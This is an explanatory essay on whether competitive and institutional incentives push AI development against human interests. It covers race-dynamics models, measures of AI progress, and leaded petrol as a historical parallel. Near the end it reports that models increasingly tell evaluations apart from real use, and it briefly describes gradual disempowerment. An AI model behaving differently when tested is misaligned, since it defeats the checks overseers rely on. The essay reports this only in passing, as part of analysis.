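# Do economic and institutional incentives already override human interests in AI development?

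## What would it mean for incentives to override human interests?

AI companies, their investors and governments decide how fast artificial intelligence develops and what it is used for. Some economists and AI researchers argue that these decision-makers no longer have much choice. In their view, rewards and penalties such as market share, funding and military advantage now set the pace and direction of AI development, even when an available alternative would be better for people. This is the override claim, and it could be true even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

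In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies (those that train some of the most capable AI models) signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI, or deliberately limiting how fast its capabilities advance. The signatories, who included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

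The signatures show what insiders believe about their own position. To judge whether they are right, a reader needs four terms.

An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one choice better than another for the person or organisation choosing. For example, a waiter who depends on tips has an incentive to smile.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in making it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, gives the example of a noisy bakery. The noise disturbs the neighbours, and customers may well prefer quiet bakeries in general, but a bakery that spends nothing on reducing noise can sell cheaper bread and win them over.

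In race dynamics, each competitor gains by moving faster or spending less on safety, although all would be better off if all held back. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used an example from a magazine report on ice hockey, written when players went bareheaded. Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that going without was foolish but said, as quoted on the teaching site EconPort, "I don't because the other guys don't." He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players almost always favour a rule requiring helmets when they vote in secret.

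A proxy metric is a measurable stand-in for something valuable but hard to measure. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. A school judged by its marks will drill pupils on past papers, which can raise marks without improving understanding much.

### How strong is the claim?

"Incentives override human interests" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

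The weak form of the claim is that incentives distort AI development somewhat. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises work in which Daron Acemoglu showed that externalities and other market failures can systematically push technology away from the path that would be best for society. Acemoglu and Johnson then argued that the AI industry's incentives favour automating work over helping people do it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to safety. When harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, companies have less reason to spend money preventing them. The victim of a fake intimate image, for example, suffers harm that the developer doesn't. The weak form is probably true, but it is also true of most industries, including many that have made people much better off, so it doesn't by itself show that incentives override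 human interests.

In the middle form, no single participant can slow down even if all of them want to. This is the hockey players' problem, and the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories describe the same one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do best by betraying the other and both end up worse off. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes an extreme case, in which competition could keep everyone at work on superintelligence even if they all thought it was leading to extinction and would give up a good deal of wealth to lower the risk. One reader of the essay replied that a worker who quits changes little, because the company hires someone else, but a chief executive controls where the money goes, so carrying on may not be his best move. Some participants may therefore be able to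 slow down even if others cannot.

The strong form of the claim is that society as a whole can no longer steer AI development, whether through companies, markets or law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses how this could happen. People might hand influence to more competent AI systems in small steps, each one voluntary, that together add up to a loss of human control. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

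Judging by their proposals, people who complain about incentives in AI often stop short of the strong form. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories petition a government, which makes sense only if governments can still act. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) state a very sweeping version of the weak form, writing that competition, profit and speed are "misaligned with safety, ethics, and sustainability". Yet they also propose reforms, including resource caps and governing AI as a commons.

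### What counts as people's interests?

"Human interests" can be measured in at least three ways. The first is welfare, or how well people's lives go, including their health and income. The second is what people actually choose, such as by buying a product or continuing to use it. The third is what they would choose if they were informed and able to coordinate, so that each person could make a choice on the condition that everyone else made it too.

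What people choose for themselves can differ substantially from what they would choose for their whole group. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. When asked how much they would need to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on, users wanted $59 on average. They were then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. The average user would pay $28 for that, and 64% of active users put a negative value on TikTok's existence. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out.

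TikTok is therefore good for its users if we judge by the choices they actually make, but bad for most of them if we judge by the choices they would make together. Welfare is a separate question. Earlier research that Bursztyn and colleagues cite found that the spread of social media can harm mental health, though a student might reasonably care about other things too.

One reason to doubt the reversal is that students in the Instagram half of the study put the odds of a campus-wide switch-off at only about 45%, so the second question was partly hypothetical for them. But students who thought the switch-off more likely valued the platform even less. The same procedure gave a positive value for navigation apps, which makes it hard to attribute the reversal to the wording or a general dislike of phones. Bursztyn and colleagues reported the same reversal in the version that the *American Economic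 Review* published in 2025. The dollar figures shouldn't be applied to chatbots, but with chatbots too, heavy use doesn't show whether users are glad the product exists.

A more basic objection is that there is no such thing as humanity's interests. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that they are "neither well defined nor internally consistent", and that serving one part of society often harms another. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who speaks for humanity in general, but it weakens the override claim less, because that claim only compares two paths. Someone can show that a particular group would do better on a stated measure under a particular alternative without knowing what is best for everybody. Where measures or groups conflict, anyone who judges the claim has to state which measure or group they are relying on.

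### Why speed alone proves nothing

AI is developing very fast by most measures, but the pace can't prove that incentives override human interests, because at least three other explanations fit it too. People who accept the claim still often cite the pace as proof.

People might want AI to develop at this pace. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. As the TikTok example shows, these figures are evidence of what people choose, but of little else. The pace might also be good for people, whether or not they asked for it, if it brings treatments or cheaper goods sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts non-coercive competition as a major force behind human progress, so competition is not a sign of harm here.

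Another possible explanation is that states demand speed for security. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown by the US alone would hand the lead to China, and Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) describes Donald Trump warning that tighter safety rules could do the same. This explanation is hard to classify because rivalry between states can itself be a race. If the American government speeds up for fear that China will, it could be serving Americans well given what China does, even though both populations would be safer if both governments held back.

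A slow pace would prove just as little. Incentives can also hold back research that people need, as the history of leaded petrol shows.

### Four tests

What would separate the override claim from its rivals? Each rival explanation suggests something to check.

To say that incentives override human interests, we need to show that people could achieve a better alternative by acting together, since the current path may already be the best available. A slower path is better only if people gain more from it than they lose through the delay.

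Incentives override human interests only if they are the reason nobody takes a path that would serve those interests better. If the people in charge don't know about the better path, or honestly judge it to be worse, the problem is a mistake, and information should fix it.

Leaders may know they are acting against human interests and be able to change course, but prefer the money. That is ordinary misconduct, and better leaders would fix it. The middle form holds only if leaders who departed from the incentive would lose their positions, or at least if a rival would take over the same work and continue it.

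Even if the leaders can't change course, voters, courts or regulators might be able to change the incentives. The strong form of the claim is true only if their attempts fail too.

| Test | Evidence that would pass it | Evidence that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| A better alternative exists | People do better, on a stated measure, under a path that is feasible | The alternative costs people more than it saves them |
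| Incentives explain why it is not taken | Decision-makers knew of it and turned it down for money or advantage; behaviour shifts when the pay-off shifts | They did not know, or honestly disagreed; or informed people prefer the current path |
| The people in charge cannot depart from the incentives | Those who held back lost funding, customers or their jobs, and rivals filled the gap | Somebody held back and stayed in business |
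| Attempts at correction fail | Companies or states block, evade or reverse new rules and agreements | A rule or agreement changes behaviour and lasts |

The weak form needs the first two tests, the middle form adds the third, and the strong form needs all four.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors researchers discovered in December 1921 that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, the mistimed burning that limits an engine's power. Lead was already known to be poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within a week, some after violent delirium. Yet by 1930 about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

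There was a better alternative to leaded petrol. Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, shows that petrol blended with 10–20% ethyl alcohol had the same anti-knock effect, and that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. Lead cost only about a penny per gallon, and a 1986 toxicology textbook still maintained that nobody had found a cost-effective substitute. But leaded petrol was clearly worse for people's welfare. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* lists lead's harms as lost IQ in children, and heart disease, stroke and early death in adults. Motorists bought leaded petrol anyway because they liked the extra power, so judging their interests by their choices would favour it.

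Incentives explain most of the rest. Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors laboratory, calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could earn about $36 million a year. In 1925 he told chemists that lead was the only material available to prevent engine knock, although three years earlier he had written about alcohol and benzene as anti-knock fuels. Officials acted partly out of ignorance. In January 1926, a government committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, relying on an exposure estimate that turned out to be far too low. But that estimate was based on a test by the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, so the incentive also contributed to the officials' ignorance.

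The third test gives the opposite result, at least early on. *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* notes that large rivals such as Arco and Sunoco were already selling high-octane petrol without lead, and Standard Oil had a successful benzene blend. General Motors and its partners could have sold other products. It is harder to say whether a small refiner could still have avoided lead in 1930, when nearly every competitor used it.

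Correction failed for about fifty years. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales after the deaths, but the 1926 finding cleared the way for the fuel. The committee asked for the investigation to continue, and for four decades most of the research came from a laboratory whose director was also Ethyl's medical director. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how this ended with the 1973 federal rule limiting lead in petrol, which Bridbord and Hanson drafted as young employees of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job while he was working on the rule. The industry warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one small, older refinery did.

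They doubt the rule would have been possible without the Clean Air Act of 1970 and an agency with the authority to use it. An environmental group then won a court order that forced the EPA to decide. Luck also helped, because new cars needed catalytic converters to meet other pollution limits, and lead ruins catalytic converters. In *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Mielke (2018) credits the 1975 converter requirement with a rapid fall in lead pollution. Between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, the share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98%.

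Leaded petrol therefore fits the weak form of the claim but, for the 1920s, not the middle one. The result of the fourth test depends on the date and the country. Someone applying it in 1965 could have pointed to four decades of failure, but would have been wrong to conclude that the problem could not be corrected. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) records that 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, and that the last of them, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021.

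## How fast is AI developing, and what drives the pace?

Researchers have no agreed unit for AI progress. They mostly track the length of the tasks a model can finish, its scores across many tests, and its share of the work of building new models. By all three measures, development appears to have sped up since 2024, at least in programming and mathematics.

### The length of task that AI can finish

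METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

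A model with a 27-hour horizon could not necessarily replace an employee for three working days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and that someone who knew the project would be quicker. A computer can also check the answers to these test tasks, which is impossible for most real work.

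The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

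A more serious doubt is whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark trend implied a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible, which would make the internal figures look worse than they should, but it would take many impossible tasks to explain a gap that large.

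### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. As the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, the method is item response theory, which lets researchers compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works in the same way. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

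P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the main acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. This roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

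Epoch AI found the same kind of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, but warned that all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both subjects, where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools.

Whether AI is improving "twice as fast" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI capability has units like that. Ten points near the top of the index could be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten points lower down.

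Companies have begun to publish a more technical measure too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shared Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Reasoning models owe much of their skill to that stage, so loss alone would miss a good part of the recent progress.

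### How much AI research AI does

If AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, each generation could speed up the development of the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The share of AI research done by AI is therefore important to track, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report it regularly.

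In the most detailed outside assessment so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guessed AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

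Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So competition limits what the public can learn about the pace, although the secrecy may slow Anthropic's rivals a little.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling of overall AI progress would imply that researchers' labour had become about ten times as productive. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments.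 If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain, twelvefold, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

Other evidence suggests that AI researchers still need to do a great deal themselves. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful.

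### Does money set the speed?

Capital is the most obvious driver. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will exceed $7 trillion over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. Many people think this money more or less buys progress, since bigger data centres can train bigger models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes instead that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Outsiders had usually guessed that the models took more computation.

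An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $140 million to $210 million, a small fraction of the $1.4 trillion invested each year. Most of that investment must therefore go to other things, probably including serving customers and running experiments.

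Outside estimates also attribute the larger share of progress to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If training compute (the computing power used to train a model) triples over the same year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows eighteenfold, and algorithms account for 62% of the doublings. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of progress at perhaps 60% to 80%.

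The pace of AI development probably depends on more than money. If money alone set it, the company with the largest training run would always have the best model, which is hard to believe given Kaplan's figures. Money still matters, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

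labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive and compute stays fixed, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also buys four times as much compute for experiments, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute, because faster researchers have more ideas to test, and that accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR, which saw internal data, guessed 80%, so his figure may be too low. Still, his argument shows how money can matter a lot even when progress is attributed to algorithms.

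The contributions of algorithms and training compute are hard to separate as well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic advances help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, the same technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Some gains that seem to come from better ideas therefore also depend on having bought enough compute for large runs.

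Capital probably explains a large part of the pace, mostly by funding experiments rather than ever-larger training runs. Investors can earn their return by selling things that help people, so this funding alone doesn't put them at odds with the public. Their interests conflict with the public's when faster development earns them more and leaves everyone else with the added risk.

### Shareholders and customers

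Once investors have paid a high price for a company, its managers have to produce the growth that justifies it. A standard formula for the value of a share shows why:

value = next year's payout ÷ (required return − expected growth)

Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $50 billion next year. If they require a 10% return and expect the payments to grow 5% a year, the company is worth $1 trillion. If they stop expecting growth, it is worth $500 billion. Executives' shares would lose half their value even if the company kept all its customers. Delaying a release by a few months wouldn't cause this drop, but a decision that made investors doubt the company's long-term growth might.

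Anthropic's recent stock market listing, which Newsroom America describes as a blockbuster, could create this kind of pressure, but it can't have caused the acceleration that Epoch AI measured, which began in 2024. Private investors may have applied similar pressure earlier.

Listing also benefits the public, because companies that sell shares have to disclose important risks. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The company meets that threshold if its rate of progress doubles and it can plausibly attribute the doubling to AI.

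Customers push in the same direction as shareholders, since they tend to choose the most capable model they can afford and their payments help fund the next one. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every week, so their demand must explain a good part of the spending. Customer demand is the driver least at odds with the public if we judge by what people choose, though the TikTok experiment showed that people can choose differently on their own than they would together.

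But customers can't choose models that companies keep for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be consistent with steady progress and a single jump at one release. The case for a continuing acceleration at Anthropic depends partly on internal models' scores. Companies have their own reasons to build internal models, including faster research, so customer demand explains that part of the pace only indirectly.

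### Rivalry between states

In July 2025, Donald Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. His administration called its AI policy plan *Winning the Race*. Companies can infer from such statements that the government will judge AI policy partly by whether the US stays ahead of China.

It is hard to measure how much rivalry between the US and China speeds up AI development. Private companies employ the researchers and pay for most of the chips, and they would have competed with one another anyway. The rivalry seems to matter more as a reason not to slow down, because anyone who proposes a limit has to explain what China will do. It can also slow development. In October 2022, the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models.

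Whether this incentive conflicts with the public interest depends largely on whether both governments would accept a limit they could verify. We can't tell from talk of winning whether they would, and such talk may make it harder to find out.

### Researchers' own ambition

Many researchers would want to build more capable AI even if nobody paid them extra for it. In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was gloomy about how governments would use AI. When asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

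Companies now set deadlines for this sort of ambition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI argues that such a system could improve human welfare and help make AI safe, but adds that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue.

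Ambition probably explains much of the direction of AI research but less of its speed, which also depends on access to chips. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a profit-seeking arm in 2019, largely to raise money for the computing power its ambitions required.

Researchers who go fast because they believe doing so will cure diseases aren't evidence for the override claim, even if they are wrong. Others may go fast for the thrill or the fame, which are incentives in the sense used here, but competition doesn't force those incentives on them. Only someone who would rather go slower but can't fits the middle form of the claim, and some company leaders say this describes them.

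### If society changes more slowly than AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Kapoor and his colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits METR's experience with the tests that AI designed.

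If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, fast development is less alarming than the time horizons make it seem. Effects that depend on widespread adoption, such as those on jobs, would arrive slowly enough for voters and courts to respond. This weakens the strong form of the override claim, which holds only if attempts at correction fail. The three call for institutional reform, so they evidently think correction is possible.

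Their argument is less effective against the weak and middle forms of the claim. Companies could still be developing AI faster than people would collectively choose, even if the consequences took years to appear. Employers and governments also have their own incentives when they decide how to adopt AI, so even slow adoption can harm people.

Some effects of AI don't depend on society adapting first. A criminal, for example, can use a capable model to attack a hospital's computers without any formal retraining. AI research also faces unusually few obstacles to adopting AI, because the companies that build the models are the first to use them. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were already running up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

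## How can careful companies end up in a race that none of them wants?

Some leaders of AI companies say they would rather go slower but can't. This could be true, though it sounds like an excuse, since going fast has made many of them rich. A little arithmetic shows how companies could end up in a race even if every one of them understands the risk and would prefer to be careful.

### Two companies and one prize

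Suppose two equally skilled companies are competing to build a very powerful AI system. The winner earns 100, in whatever units, and the loser earns nothing. If the work causes a catastrophe, nobody earns anything and each company loses 50. Each company can be careful or fast:

- If both are careful, each has an equal chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%.
- If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time unless there is a catastrophe, and the risk is 10%.
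- If both are fast, their chances are equal again, and the risk is 20%.

A company's payoff is what it can expect to earn minus what it can expect to lose. When both companies are careful, each gets 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 50 = 48. The same calculation gives the other payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 48 | 4 |
| Company is fast | 76 | 30 |

If its rival is careful, a company gets 76 by going fast and 48 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 30 by going fast and 4 by being careful. Going fast is better for the company in both cases, so both companies go fast and each gets 30, when each could have had 48 if both had been careful. Neither is more likely to win than if both had been careful, and the risk of catastrophe is ten times as high.

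A worse catastrophe changes the result only if the companies themselves bear enough of the loss. Let L be each company's loss from the catastrophe. If its rival is careful, a company gets 49 − 0.02L by being careful and 81 − 0.1L by going fast, so being careful is better once L exceeds 400. If its rival goes fast, the company gets 9 − 0.1L by being careful and 40 − 0.2L by going fast, so being careful is better once L exceeds 310. L must therefore exceed 400, four times the prize, for being careful to be the better choice whatever the rival does.

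Few companies can lose four times what they hope to win. Shareholders lose at most what they invested, so the company's own loss, L, can stay small even when the catastrophe is enormous.

Other people bear the rest of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose their share is 1,000. Their expected loss is then 20 when both companies are careful and 200 when both are fast. The payoffs in the table stay the same, because neither company counts this loss. Racing leaves the two companies 36 worse off between them and raises everyone else's expected loss by 180. It would benefit the public only if getting the AI system sooner were worth more than 180 to the public. If each company had to count half of the public's loss, L would rise to 550 and both would be careful, which is the idea behind making companies liable for the harm they cause.

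### How much of the race comes from the prize?

The uncounted harm is only one cause of the race. Suppose the two companies agree in advance to split the 100 equally, whoever wins. If its rival is careful, a company gets 48 by being careful and 40 by going fast. If its rival goes fast, it gets 40 by being careful and 30 by going fast. So both companies are careful, even though L is still only 50 and they ignore the public.

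Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two causes separately. In the model, three companies competing for a prize decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each considers the danger its speed creates for itself but not for the other two. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If one rule bound all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The prize explains about 65% of that difference in risk, and the danger each company ignores explains the rest. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains about 44%.

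These figures don't show how dangerous the real race is. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would race at that speed. Gan therefore assumed a race and worked out what must be driving it. The model's common rule also serves only the companies, since it leaves out losses to customers and the public, who might want yet another pace.

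Still, both calculations suggest that a company can fully understand the danger and race anyway because of what it would lose to a rival. Telling such a company more about the risk won't help much unless the information changes what it stands to lose.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

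A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all teams have chosen the same safety level s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

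s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that fraction is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone.

To see what the formula implies, set µ to 2 and e to 1. Differences in skill can then add up to 2 points to a team's score, while giving up all safety adds only 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
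|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. But if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters enough, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

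Reducing enmity helps a great deal. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five uninformed teams drops from 60% to 20%.

More surprisingly, teams that know one another's capabilities take bigger risks than teams that know nothing about them, because they can see when a rival is close. The leading team gives up just enough safety to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety depends on the size of its lead. With e at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

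The case against companies publishing more about their progress is probably weaker than the 2013 model suggests. The teams in that model choose their safety level only once, while real companies can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Its setup seems closer to the real AI industry, where companies watch each other's releases closely.

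There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave in such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants were driven towards unsafe development when they fell behind. This is a reason to worry about companies in second or third place, which the two-company example can't represent because its companies start level. However, the participants were playing a game and couldn't cause a real catastrophe.

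### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In a newer model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

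They also find that, once the risk is taken into account, AGI is worth having for the company that builds it only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value, yet companies race anyway. Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

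The two-company example shows the same thing if L rises from 50 to 300. Each company now gets −20 when both are fast, compared with 43 when both are careful. But a company that chose to be careful while its rival stayed fast would get −21, and one that dropped out would get about −30, because its rival could still cause the catastrophe.

These results hold only if being first is far more valuable than being second, a catastrophe would also hurt companies that stayed out of the race, and resources are so scarce that moving faster means doing less safety work. If a company can hire as many safety researchers as it likes without slowing down, much of the conflict between speed and safety disappears. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that giving companies more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few companies it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra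 money on safety.

Economists disagree about whether more companies make things worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens the survival of them all if it exceeds an unknown threshold. In this analysis, extra players reduce recklessness, perhaps because each has a smaller chance of the prize and so less reason to risk everything for it. The important step in this model is from one competitor to two. Breaking up a large AI company might therefore raise or lower the risk, and we can't tell which from the models without better evidence about what companies are competing for.

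The models also give different results when one company holds back. In the two-company example, the rival of a careful company goes fast and takes most of the prize. But Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a company's competitors should slow down too if it can convince them that it will be careful. Companies in their model can choose from a range of speeds, so a rival facing less pressure can slow down slightly. Gan gets a result in between, where rivals slow only part of the way and the industry gets much less safety than a common rule would provide. If one company's restraint encourages others to hold back, company leaders have more freedom than the prisoner's dilemma implies, and the middle form of the override claim is weaker.

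### What do experts make of it?

A model can show that a race is possible, but not how much harm to expect from one. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses hard-to-trace harms, which are one reason to think L is small in practice. For instance, if nobody can trace a cyberattack to the AI model that helped with it, the developer loses nothing from the attack.

Companies also have less incentive to invest in safety if customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, because they can't charge more for a model that took an extra six months of safety work. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary.

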